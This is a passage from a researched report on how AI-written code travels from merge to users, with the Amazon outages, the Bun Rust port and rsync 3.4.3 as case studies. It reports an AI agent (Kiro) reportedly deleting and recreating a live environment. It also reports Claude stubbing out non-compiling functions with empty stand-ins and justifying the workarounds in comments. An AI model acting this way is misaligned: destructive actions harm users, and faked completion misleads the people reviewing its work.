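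About 1.1 million of the package versions had a vulnerable dependency, and just under a third of these depended on it directly. Only 1.2% of the 1.1 million, roughly 14,000, had a call path to the vulnerable code. Searching only direct dependencies would have found more than half of those 14,000, and searching three levels of dependencies would have found 94%. Code deep in the tree is therefore sometimes called, but much less often than it is present.

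Counting possible calls instead of presence also changes the ranking of dangerous packages. A flaw in netty-codec-http, a networking library, was present in 142,177 package versions, but only 90 could call it. A flaw in dom4j, which reads a common data format, was present in 47,820, and 1,438 could call it. The networking flaw was present in about three times as many package versions, but about 16 times as many could call the dom4j flaw. A maintainer therefore can't tell from the number of programs that contain her library how many would be affected by a change to one function.

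Other studies find a larger share of real cases, though still a minority. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, took warnings from two widely used scanners, which compare a program's dependency list with vulnerability databases. They checked 113 warnings for 16 projects by hand and confirmed 9. They also tested 12 popular projects in the language Go, whose vulnerability database records which functions are affected. An automated analysis found that 31 of 121 reported vulnerabilities (26%) were reachable, compared with 1.2% in the Java study. Part of the gap arises because the Go test counted individual warnings for popular projects, while the Java study counted every package version in a year's worth of releases.

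Reachability analysis can wrongly mark code as unreachable, which is dangerous because people may then stop investigating it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked such results by running the programs. An analysis built on Joern, a tool that derives call graphs from source code, had marked 123 functions as unreachable in asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. When they ran asciinema, 113 of the 123 executed. All five security warnings that the analysis had dismissed concerned functions that ran. In a second program, Sublist3r, 19 of the 24 functions marked unreachable executed.

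Most of the missed calls were of two kinds. Python programs often store functions, classes and objects in variables and call them later, and the analysis couldn't always determine what a variable would hold. Python also runs some functions without a visible call in the code, such as when a program reads certain properties of an object. The analysis missed more calls of this kind in asciinema. A missed call also makes functions reached only through it appear unreachable, so restoring four calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable again. The researchers chose these two programs because Joern's call graph disagreed with a handmade one, so we shouldn't expect 92% of such verdicts to be wrong in general. But they also cite an npm tool that missed 48% of the cases in a comparison with manual checking.

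Errors of this size would change the Java result but not overturn it. If Mir and colleagues had missed nine out of every ten real call paths, the share of packages that could call the vulnerable code would rise from 1.2% to about 12%. Their method also overcounts, because it includes some calls that would never happen in practice. So vulnerable code's presence in a dependency tree is a poor estimate of harm in Java, and probably elsewhere, even though a single "not reachable" result is weak evidence that a particular program is safe.

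Estimating the expected harm of a merged change therefore means splitting the share of users who trigger a defect into two factors: the share whose program calls the changed function, and the share of those who supply the input that causes the failure. If the change reaches one million users and 0.5% of their programs call the function (about the share for the most widespread flaw in the Java study), only 5,000 users could encounter the defect. For the main function of a date library, the first factor might be close to 100%, so the Java average would give the maintainer in Ohio little reassurance.

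Some code does harm even though the finished program never calls it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for working with language models. A compromised dependency in its build pipeline let attackers publish a release that stole cloud passwords and keys from the people who installed it. A search for calls from LiteLLM's own functions would not have found that dependency, because it ran during the build.

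None of these studies separates AI-written from human-written code. Most of their data are also too old to be much use for studying coding agents: the npm snapshot dates from 2020, the Java releases from 2021 and 2022, and CSIRO's list of packages from 2023. Package managers select packages by name and version, regardless of who wrote the code, so an AI-written change travels through the dependency graph the same way a human-written one does. The studies don't establish whether AI-written changes go more often into packages with large reach, or whether they alter functions that many programs call.

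AI World's count of agents' pull requests in critical open-source projects comes closest to answering the first of these questions. It suggests that AI-written changes are entering widely used packages, but it doesn't track them downstream. Researchers could track at least the commits marked as an agent's by identifying the releases that contain them and the programs whose dependencies resolve to those releases.

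## How a merged change reaches users through automatic deployment and updates

When the pharmacy's programmer merged the refreshed lockfile, the merge started the company's *deployment pipeline*, the automatic steps that turn merged code into software customers use. The build pipeline is the first part.

### From merge to full rollout

Companies arrange these steps differently, but a typical pipeline for a website looks like this:

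| Step | What triggers it | Signal | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | An approval, or a standing rule whose conditions hold | Review comments, test results | Usually |
| Build | The merge | Whether the code and its dependencies assemble without an error | No |
| Automated tests | A finished build | Passes and failures | No |
| Canary (say 1% of users) | Passing tests | Crashes, error messages and response times, compared with the old version | No |
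| Wider stages (say 10%, then 50%) | A set time without an alarm | The same signals from more users | Sometimes |
| Full rollout | The last stage ending without an alarm | The same signals, plus complaints | Rarely |
| Automatic rollback | A signal crossing a preset limit | Usually the error rate | No, engineers hear about it afterwards |

People make decisions about the lower rows in advance. An engineer may have written the rule "roll back if more than 1% of requests fail for five minutes" two years ago, without any particular change in mind. Such a rule can stop a bad release faster than a person could, but only if the release fails in a way the engineer thought to measure.

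A company can roll back a website within seconds or minutes because the code runs on its own servers. The old version is still there, and the company directs visitors back to it. Rolling back doesn't undo what the new version already did, such as sending emails or overwriting records. If the new version changed the database format, the old one may be unable to read it.

### Programs that update themselves

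A browser or a phone app runs on machines that the company doesn't control. Typically, the installed program checks the company's server every few hours for a newer version. If there is one, the program downloads it, verifies its digital signature to confirm that the company published it, and installs it at the next restart. The server can offer the new version to a small random share of machines first. Some projects, including Bun, also publish test builds for volunteers before the regular release. The owner of the machine usually doesn't choose the particular version, because she accepted automatic updates when she set up the device.

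The company can stop offering a bad version immediately, but machines that already have it keep it until another update replaces it. Most updaters only move to higher version numbers, so the company has to publish the old code again under a higher one. On Apple's App Store, a developer can spread an automatic update over seven days and pause it partway, but can't remove it from phones that already have it. The replacement reaches only machines that are switched on, online and working well enough to run the updater.

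On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The fault had nothing to do with AI-written code. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, and the company sent it small files describing new patterns of attack, separately from new versions of the program itself. According to the company's analysis, one of that day's files made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. Falcon then read memory it should not have read, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because of a separate bug.

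The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed again at every start, before they could fetch a corrected file, so technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand on each one.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither safeguard applied to the pattern files, which went to everyone, so even customers who had chosen to stay behind received the bad one. A canary group of a hundred machines would almost certainly have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike has since begun to release pattern files in stages as well.

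### What a canary can detect

Most defects are much rarer than that. If a defect shows in a fraction p of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance that it shows at least once in n canary sessions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defect that appears in 1 of 10,000 sessions has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 canary sessions, and about a 95% chance in 30,000. Generally, a 95% chance takes about 3/p sessions, where p is the fraction of sessions in which the defect appears. In the remaining 5% of cases, the company could release the defect without having seen it. On a service with ten million sessions a day, it would then appear about a thousand times a day.

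The formula also shows that a team is less likely to catch a defect in the canary group when it ships more often. If the canary group produces 30,000 sessions a day, a team that releases once a day has a 95% chance of seeing the defect. With six releases a day, each gets 5,000 sessions and the chance falls to 39%. The team can avoid this by enlarging the canary group, which exposes more people to each defect, or by bundling the six changes into one release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

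A defect can cause crashes without engineers noticing it. Suppose the old version crashes in 10 of every 10,000 sessions and the defect adds one more. In 30,000 sessions, the engineers would expect 30 crashes without the defect, give or take five or six, so 33 would look ordinary. To catch the increase 95% of the time, while raising a false alarm on only 5% of harmless releases, they would need about 1.1 million sessions. Good monitoring tools do better by grouping crashes by where in the code they happen, so a crash in a new place can stand out after two or three reports.

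Sessions aren't independent either. The 30,000 sessions might come from 3,000 people who each open the app ten times. If the defect occurs in every session on phones that one person in 10,000 uses, and never on other phones, the chance that the canary group includes an affected person is only 26%. The chance is zero if the defect affects only users in Britain and the company picks its canary group in Ohio.

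### Errors that leave no signal

Some defects never change anything that the pipeline measures. If q is the chance that an occurrence of the defect produces a measured signal, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

When q is zero, P is zero no matter how large n is. q was zero for the pharmacy's wrong date, so a canary of ten million people would have looked as healthy as one of a hundred. The woman in Leeds might complain after going to the pharmacy on the wrong day, but the rollout will have finished long before then.

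Weakened security can go unnoticed in the same way. Even without the check on redirect addresses, Cloudflare's library logged honest users in correctly, and a server would have recorded a theft as a successful login. Lost data can stay hidden even longer. If a notes app stops saving one kind of attachment without producing an error, its users find out months later, when they look for a file.

For defects like these, staging only delays the harm. The delay helps if it gives someone time to find the defect by other means, but the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the code has no such defects.

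### Amazon's outages and the role of AI

News organisations have tied several outages at Amazon to AI coding tools, though Amazon disputes most of their reporting. The earliest was in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

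Amazon confirmed an interruption to one service, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Even so, it now requires a second person's review before anyone gets access to running systems. According to the newspaper, Kiro acted directly on a running system, so the case concerns how much access an agent should have and provides little evidence about merged code.

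*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents at Amazon's retail business in one week of March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. At the time, Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times later saw a briefing note for an internal meeting. As quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (meaning that each had widespread effects) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document by the time of the meeting.

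Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI because its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

The note and the denial contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Roytburg describes a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covers a few outages within one week. "AI-assisted" is also a broader category than "AI-written", since it includes changes an engineer writes himself after taking a model's bad advice. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell whether AI-written code contributed to the earlier incidents.

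The accounts also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, under which engineers must get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be true if the reset applies to everyone who works on those systems, with or without AI.

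Amazon has admitted to one retail outage in which an AI tool gave bad advice. The public record doesn't establish that merged AI-written code caused any of these failures. This is only weak evidence that such code rarely causes failures, because companies seldom disclose whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code.

### Whether more AI-written code reaches users

AI tools seem to increase the amount of code developers write more than the number of releases they make. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier. They estimate that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raise a developer's commits by 180%, the number of projects the developer works on by 50%, and releases by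 30%.

The increase also shrinks between writing code and releasing it when interactive agents are considered alone, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The effect on releases varies a lot by tool, with users of Claude Code making 29% more, while the estimate for users of OpenAI's Codex was indistinguishable from zero. Autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves, so the 30% includes nothing from them.

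The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still do the later steps, and more code is a poor substitute for their time. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, where a value near zero means that one input can hardly replace the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong a limit this is. If X is the supply of code, H is human effort, both start at 1, and they have equal weight, output is

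Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by 26%.

The amount of changed code that reaches users can increase by more than the number of releases does, because a release can contain any number of changes. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, there are more than twice as many commits per release as before. Some of those commits go into projects that never release anything, but the rest make releases larger and therefore more likely to contain a defect. If each change has a 2% chance of a defect, a release of ten changes has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a release of 22 changes has a 36% chance.

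Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in three of them, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps mostly have few users or none, so their defects affect few people. These figures don't capture AI-written changes to apps that already have millions of users, or companies' internal software.

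*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on code inside a company. It followed 802 developers at a business-software company whose technology chief had asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer, among the 564 with at least three active months, was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The paper's more cautious estimate of the part associated with AI use is lower, at 1.46 times, because output was also rising across the company for other reasons.

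The company merged most of the extra pull requests. The total number tripled, while the share merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. This is moderately reassuring, since a large increase in bad code should have caused a large increase in reverts. But users are affected by the number of bad changes rather than their share, and reverts per developer still rose by an estimated 1.4 times. Reverts also leave out errors that the team doesn't notice. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and incidents, and the study stops at the merge.

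Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically after an AI review. If a company that does this also uses continuous deployment, a change written by a model can reach every customer without anyone deciding on that particular change.

Other companies are adjusting their pipelines to handle more code changes. Spotify reviewed its quality controls after its monthly code changes more than doubled, and it changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Many teams may not have had such an increase. CircleCI (2026), which sells build and test pipelines, compared 28 million automated runs from September 2025 with the year before and found 59% more activity on average but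 only 4% more for the median team. The median team's runs on the main branch, where merged code lives, fell by 7%, according to Thoughtworks, the consultancy that sponsored the report. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A failed run often means that a test caught a problem before release, so some of these failures probably protected users. The data predate the 2026 models and don't separate AI-written code from other code.

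DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year, asks about *delivery stability*, roughly how rarely releases go wrong and need urgent repair. Encore reports that in 2024 DORA associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with an estimated 7.2% drop in stability and a 1.5% drop in the amount delivered. In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with an increase in the amount delivered but still with lower stability, according to Google Cloud (2025). DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that this was no surprise, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to deal with stability second. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on return on investment describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months and then a rise, with the worst trouble in organisations that lack clear workflows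 and strong reviews.

DORA's survey links AI to instability, but the revert rate in the study by He and colleagues stayed flat. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that AI caused the instability, while the revert rate comes from a single well-equipped company and doesn't measure most of what DORA asks about. Both findings would fit Google Cloud's explanation that more changes lead to instability where teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback, while teams that have them see gains.

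## Two AI-assisted changes followed from merge to users: Bun and rsync

In 2026, two widely used open-source projects merged changes that Claude wrote or helped to write, and enough information is public to trace how the code reached users. Bun replaced more than half a million lines at once and made a stable release fourteen weeks later. The file-copying tool rsync merged a few dozen commits, many of them to close security holes, and released them within about three weeks. Both changes passed their projects' tests but still broke things for people downstream.

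### Why Bun's developers changed language

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers and programmers' machines. It has over 22 million downloads a month (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*), and other popular tools, including Claude Code, run on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in the programming language Zig, over about a year from April 2021.

In Zig, the programmer has to make sure the program releases each piece of memory after using it. If it doesn't, its memory use keeps growing (a *memory leak*). A program that releases the same piece twice, or uses it after releasing it, can crash or corrupt data, and an attacker can sometimes exploit the error. Programmers don't have to manage memory this way in JavaScript because the engine that runs the program releases it automatically. Bun handles both manually and automatically managed memory, and its programmers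 kept making mistakes in code that combined the two. Nearly all of the 13 recent bugs that Sumner lists are leaks or invalid uses of memory.

Rust prevents many of these errors. Its compiler normally rejects programs that could use memory after releasing it, and it inserts most of the releases itself. Programmers can turn off some of the checks in blocks marked *unsafe*, which Bun needs to call C and C++ libraries. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks.

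Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun by hand and could not have fixed anything else in that time. The team had therefore settled on stricter coding rules in Zig. Sumner then decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do the translation. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

### A million lines in eleven days

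Sumner wanted a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure, so that his team would still recognise the code. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude then made a table of how long each piece of memory has to last, which Sumner read. After a trial on three files, he set Claude to work on all 1,448.

About 50 automated workflows ran over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. Typically, one instance wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and had instructions to look for errors. They caught real bugs. In one case, the new code passed memory to an outside library that would close a connection a moment later, but Rust would have released the memory immediately. The library would then have used the released memory and released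 it again. The compiler had accepted this code, even though the port was meant to eliminate this kind of error.

Some of the work went badly at first. Within about two minutes of the full run starting, instances of Claude were undoing each other's changes. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Each time, he changed the instructions and let the workflows continue, because he preferred fixing the process that produced the code to fixing the code by hand.

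Bun's existing test suite was the main evidence that the result worked. Although it was written for the Zig version, the suite is in TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript), so it could test the Rust version from the outside without changes. On Debian, a version of Linux, it makes 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and merged the code.

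The merge added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or roughly a working year. Sumner says he read a lot of the code next to the Zig original. For the rest, he checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and following the agreed rules. So his approval was mostly a judgement about the tests and the process. The tests were better evidence than usual because they predated the port, so Claude could not have written them to suit its own code. No test was missing or skipped at the end.

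### Users before the stable release

Sumner was confident enough to merge the port but not yet to release it. The new version first went out as a *canary*, Bun's name for a volunteer test build. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing every *parser* (code that reads a format such as JSON) in Bun around the clock with automatically generated input. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about 15 pull requests with fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

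On 17 June, 34 days after the merge, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that runs on the Rust port. From then on, the port was running for Claude Code users who had not chosen a test build. Startup on Linux became 10% faster and otherwise "barely anyone noticed", in Sumner's words. That is decent evidence against frequent crashes, which Anthropic would probably have seen, but weaker evidence about parts of the port that Claude Code rarely or never uses. The database company Prisma also launched a test version of its hosting service on the port, after checking whether the port fixed memory problems it had run into with the old version.

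### What the passing tests missed

By 8 July the project had fixed all 19 known regressions from the port. Sumner explains four of them, and two show especially clearly how a fault can remain even when every test passes.

The first involves *hot reloading*, which updates a web page while a programmer is still editing its code. Bun keeps a record of the files involved, and the Zig version added one of them to that record inside an *assertion*, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Assertions in Zig are ordinary function calls, so the code inside them always runs. The port used Rust's debug_assert!, which looks much the same but takes effect only in *debug builds*, the versions developers use to find errors. In a *release build*, the version users get, the compiler drops the whole statement, including the code that added the file. Hot reloading then broke in certain projects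 that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

Tests on debug builds could not have revealed the bug, since those builds still worked. On a release build, the suite would have caught it only with a test for that kind of React project. Comparing the old and new code did not help much either, because the two lines nearly match. According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Translating as literally as possible made the port easier to review in general, but it also made these errors look correct.

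The other regression came from a single number. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and when the list is full it adds overflow blocks. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. The port set the size to 64, with a comment that called this a stand-in until a later phase of the work, and the stand-in was still there after the merge. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names with up to 4,095 overflow blocks:

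8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Real projects reached the lower limit and hit an old bug that Claude had copied from the Zig code, which wrote one position past the end of the list of blocks. In the Zig version, a program would have needed 8.4 million file names to get that far. The Mac and Linux builds of that version also didn't check for writes past the end, so they would have silently overwritten other memory, while the Rust version stopped the program.

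Automated tests mostly use small examples, which don't reach the reduced limit, so rerunning the suite would not have exposed the problem. A person who read the comment might well have asked what had happened to the later phase. By Sumner's account, two AI reviewers examined every line of the translated code, which suggests they either overlooked the comment or accepted it as a plan.

One of the two remaining regressions is a case of Hyrum's law. When a certain kind of text had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last byte, while the Rust version crashed. The team changed the Rust version to ignore that byte too.

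### The case for the port

Version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixed 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version, from crashes and leaks to help text in the wrong colour. To demonstrate one of the leaks, Sumner had both versions package the same small project 2,000 times. The Zig version reached 6,745 MB of memory, while the Rust version levelled off at about 609 MB. The team had once tried to fix this leak in Zig but did not merge the fix, because it was harder to be sure it was right without automatic cleanup. The Rust version was also 2 to 5% faster in Sumner's benchmarks.

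The counts of 128 bugs fixed and 19 introduced favour the port, but they aren't directly comparable. People had up to five years to find the old bugs but only eight weeks to find the new ones, and most of Bun's users were still on the Zig version during those weeks. The 128 also include bugs that the team found with better leak detection, so the move to Rust doesn't explain all of the fixes. Neither count reflects how serious the bugs were.

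All of this evidence comes from the project itself. The post's author works for the company whose model wrote the code, and the post is good publicity for that model. Anyone can check parts of it, though, because he describes four of the mistakes in detail, gives their numbers in Bun's public issue tracker, and shows the code. His claim that doing nothing was the realistic alternative is harder to test, because the team never found out how much the stricter Zig rules it had planned would have helped.

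### The stable release and its first repair

Version 1.4.0 became the stable release on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Its announcement, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), reports over 2,900 fixed issues and says that Claude Code's typical processor use fell by more than half. Neither figure measures the port, because the issue count covers all work since version 1.3.0, including work from before the port, and jarred and colleagues attribute the lower processor use to changes in how Bun allocates and cleans up memory.

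Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September. Sumner's announcement, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), reports 202 fixed issues, but this total doesn't measure how many faults the port introduced. The announcement labels 15 entries as regressions in 1.4.0, and a sixteenth describes a command that had stopped behaving as it did in 1.3. Most of the others concern differences from Node.js (the older program that Bun aims to replace), rare crashes and other errors with no stated origin.

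jarred doesn't link any of the 15 to the port, and 1.4.0 also contained a new system for allocating memory and a rewrite of the code that handles streams of data. At least one of the 15 probably had nothing to do with the port. It affects how an array that contains itself turns into text, which is normally a job for the JavaScript engine, and the engine is a C++ library that the port left alone. So the port might account for none of the labelled regressions or for most of them.

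Whatever their cause, these 15 faults were in the stable release even though the port had been available to volunteers for three months and used in Claude Code for two. Network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. A call that deletes a folder and its contents failed, which affected Prisma's database package. Prisma had been one of the port's first outside users, but early users test the features they need, and Prisma had tested the port for leaks and lost connections.

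### rsync 3.4.3

People use rsync to copy files between computers, especially for backups. If a file has changed since the last copy, rsync can send only the changed parts. Its maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, is retired. OSnews quotes him as saying that AI-generated security reports were flooding the project, and that it needed far more tests, scanning and protective code than he wanted to write by hand when he could be out sailing. He used Claude for much of that work.

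Rsync 3.4.3 came out on 20 May 2026 and fixed six vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, according to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*. It also broke some backups, particularly those that connect to a permanently running rsync server or use rsync's incremental options. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), an independent analysis of the project's bug reports, classes 28 of the release's 34 commits as Claude's. Such commits name Claude as a co-author, which doesn't show how much of each commit Claude wrote.

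On 30 May someone opened a complaint about Claude in the project's issue tracker. It contained only a screenshot of a social media post, with no bug report, and drew over 300 comments, some of them threatening. Version 3.4.4 fixed the regressions on 8 June, 19 days after the faulty release.

The rsync project gives two reasons for the trouble, neither of which concerns who wrote the code. The first is that its test suite was too narrow to catch the problems users noticed. AlmaLinux's *import UBI rsync-3.4.4-1.el10_2*, a packaging record from a Linux distribution, includes a patch that lists Claude as co-author and repairs an earlier regression. The patch reports that all 47 tests in the full suite pass. Each test can cover several situations (a new one covers eight), so the number isn't directly comparable with Bun's 60,624, but rsync's suite is still far smaller.

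The second reason is secrecy. A project that asks thousands of people to try a security fix before release also shows attackers the hole, so few people tested 3.4.3 on unusual systems. (This conflict between fast fixes and thorough testing affects every security release.)

rsync's own history supports the second reason. Version 3.4.0, released on 14 January 2025, was also a security release, and the project had to publish 3.4.1 the very next day to repair regressions in it. Neither version contains any commits by Claude.

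### Counting rsync's bugs

*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* tests the accusation that Claude had made a stable tool worse. It assigns bug reports from the project's GitHub issue tracker, an older bug database and the mailing list to releases, then calculates each release's bugs per ten commits. Version 3.4.3 has 23 bugs in 34 commits, a rate of 6.76, which puts it at the 74th percentile of the 35 earlier releases in the data. Version 3.4.2, in which 9 of 50 commits are Claude's, has a rate of 0.80. The two rates average 3.78, and 46% of all possible pairs of earlier releases average at least as much. The analysis concludes that the Claude releases look ordinary.

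The conclusion depends heavily on how the analysis assigns bugs to releases. The old database records a version for each bug, but every other report counts against whichever release was newest when it came in. Version 3.4.0 was the newest for only one day, so most reports of its faults probably count against 3.4.1. That version then stayed the newest for fifteen months, so reports of both old and new bugs count against it. It has 102 bugs in nine commits, the highest rate in the data set. This rate is probably a product of the counting method, though the analysis presents it as a disaster that nobody noticed because there was no AI to blame.

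The release dates allow a rough correction. The analysis was online by 5 June, so it covers at most the first 16 days after rsync 3.4.3 was released.

| Release | Time as newest version | Bugs | Per 10 commits | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.1 | 468 days | 102 | 113.33 | 1.5 |
| 3.4.2 | 22 days | 4 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 3.4.3 | 16 days, up to the count | 23 | 6.76 | 10 |

Version 3.4.3 attracted about seven times as many reports per week as either of the two releases before it. This overstates the difference in quality, because reports tend to cluster just after a faulty release and the public row sent more people looking for faults. But it shows how much the comparison depends on the denominator. A short window also misses bugs that take longer to appear, and the number for 3.4.3 can only have grown since.

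The inflated figure for 3.4.1 also distorts the comparison of pairs. Any pair that includes 3.4.1 averages at least 56, and such pairs make up almost 6% of the total. The two Claude releases would have ranked in the worst 5%, a common threshold for calling a result unusual, only if 3.4.3 had drawn more than 380 bug reports in 16 days, so the test could hardly have detected a real problem. Treating 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 as a single release removes the distortion and leaves 3.4.3 at the 74th percentile, so that part of the result holds. The rate for 3.4.3 is also about four times that of the median earlier release.

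The method has other limits, some of which are stated in the analysis. It gives a typo the same weight as a failed backup. Dividing by commits favors anyone who splits the same work into more commits. Two releases are also too few for any conclusion about Claude in general, especially when one is mostly other people's work.

The count does show that rsync has had worse-looking releases without AI, which weakens the claim that rsync was flawless until Claude ruined it. But the count can't show whether Claude's code caused the regressions in 3.4.3, so the analysis's conclusion that the data rule out harm is too strong. That release had more of Claude's code, more security work and less public testing than its predecessor, and any of these could have raised the number of bugs. AI may also have contributed indirectly, as one commenter quoted in the analysis argues, because AI-generated vulnerability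 reports forced the project to change so much so quickly.

A better study would trace each bug to the commit that introduced it. Even then, if Claude's commits were no worse than the others, about 19 of the 23 bugs would come from them because they make up 82% of the release. The six other commits are too few for a useful comparison, and if Claude got the riskier security work, its commits would look worse for that reason alone.

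### Decisions and real use before general release

| | Bun's Rust port | rsync 3.4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over a million lines | 34 commits |
| Time between merge and stable release | 98 days | At most 22 days |
| Use before stable release | Volunteers, Claude Code, Prisma | Very little outside the project |
| Decisions before stable release | Merge, canary, Claude Code, Prisma's adoption, release | Merge and release |
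| Time from stable release to first repair | 15 days | 19 days |

Bun's port went through more decisions, but most of them were less independent than they appear in the table. Sumner merged the port, his team published the canary and the stable release, and the company that employs them put it into Claude Code. Only Prisma and the volunteers had no stake in the port's success. With rsync, the independent decisions came after the release, when Linux distributions chose whether to package it. The distributions had good reason to hurry, because waiting would have left known security holes open.

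Bun's use during those 98 days probably mattered more than the number of decisions. Real projects hit the limit of 270,272 file names, and by the stable release the team had fixed that and the other 18 known regressions. Each decision helped mainly by exposing the port to a new group of users while most people were still on the Zig version. rsync had no such period, so people found its regressions in their own backups. The two projects also differ in many other ways, including the size of their test suites and the roughly $165,000 that the port would have cost at Anthropic's public prices, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference came from early use. Bun 1.4.0 still had 15 regressions, which shows that a long trial can miss many of them.

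rsync has since tried to get more testing before release without giving up secrecy. Before version 3.5.0, Tridgell set up a mailing list for testers, as reported in *rsync 3.4.4 released with regression fixes*. He started it with people who had worked on earlier security problems, and the easiest way for others to join was to have someone vouch for them. The release notes from rsync for 3.5.0 list 33 security fixes, each with a test that fails on the old code, and thank six people who joined the project's administrators to help sort reports, write tests and review changes.

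A deliberate change will also break some existing set-ups. Debian warns that rsync no longer follows certain links between folders unless the links belong to the system's administrator or to the person running rsync. A backup script that relied on the old behaviour will fail until its owner changes it or switches the protection off.

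## Identifying AI-written code, and its defects, after release

rsync's users could argue about Claude's share of the blame only because Claude's name was in the commits. They had to look in the project's source code to find it, since the installed program contains no such record. For much other software, the source code has no such record either.

### Where the record of authorship ends

*Provenance* is the record of who or what produced a piece of code and how it was built. For most open-source software, this record starts in Git, the program that stores a project's commits. Each commit has an author's name and a message, and a coding agent can end the message with a credit line, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" or "Assisted-by" followed by the name of a tool.

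The credit line is optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code lets users replace its line with any text, Cursor lets them switch it off, and the default for crediting Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code changed in three releases in a row. A credit can also be wrong, because Git doesn't check it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that a tool's name may match a person's, and Khosravani and Mockus found human authors named Claude.

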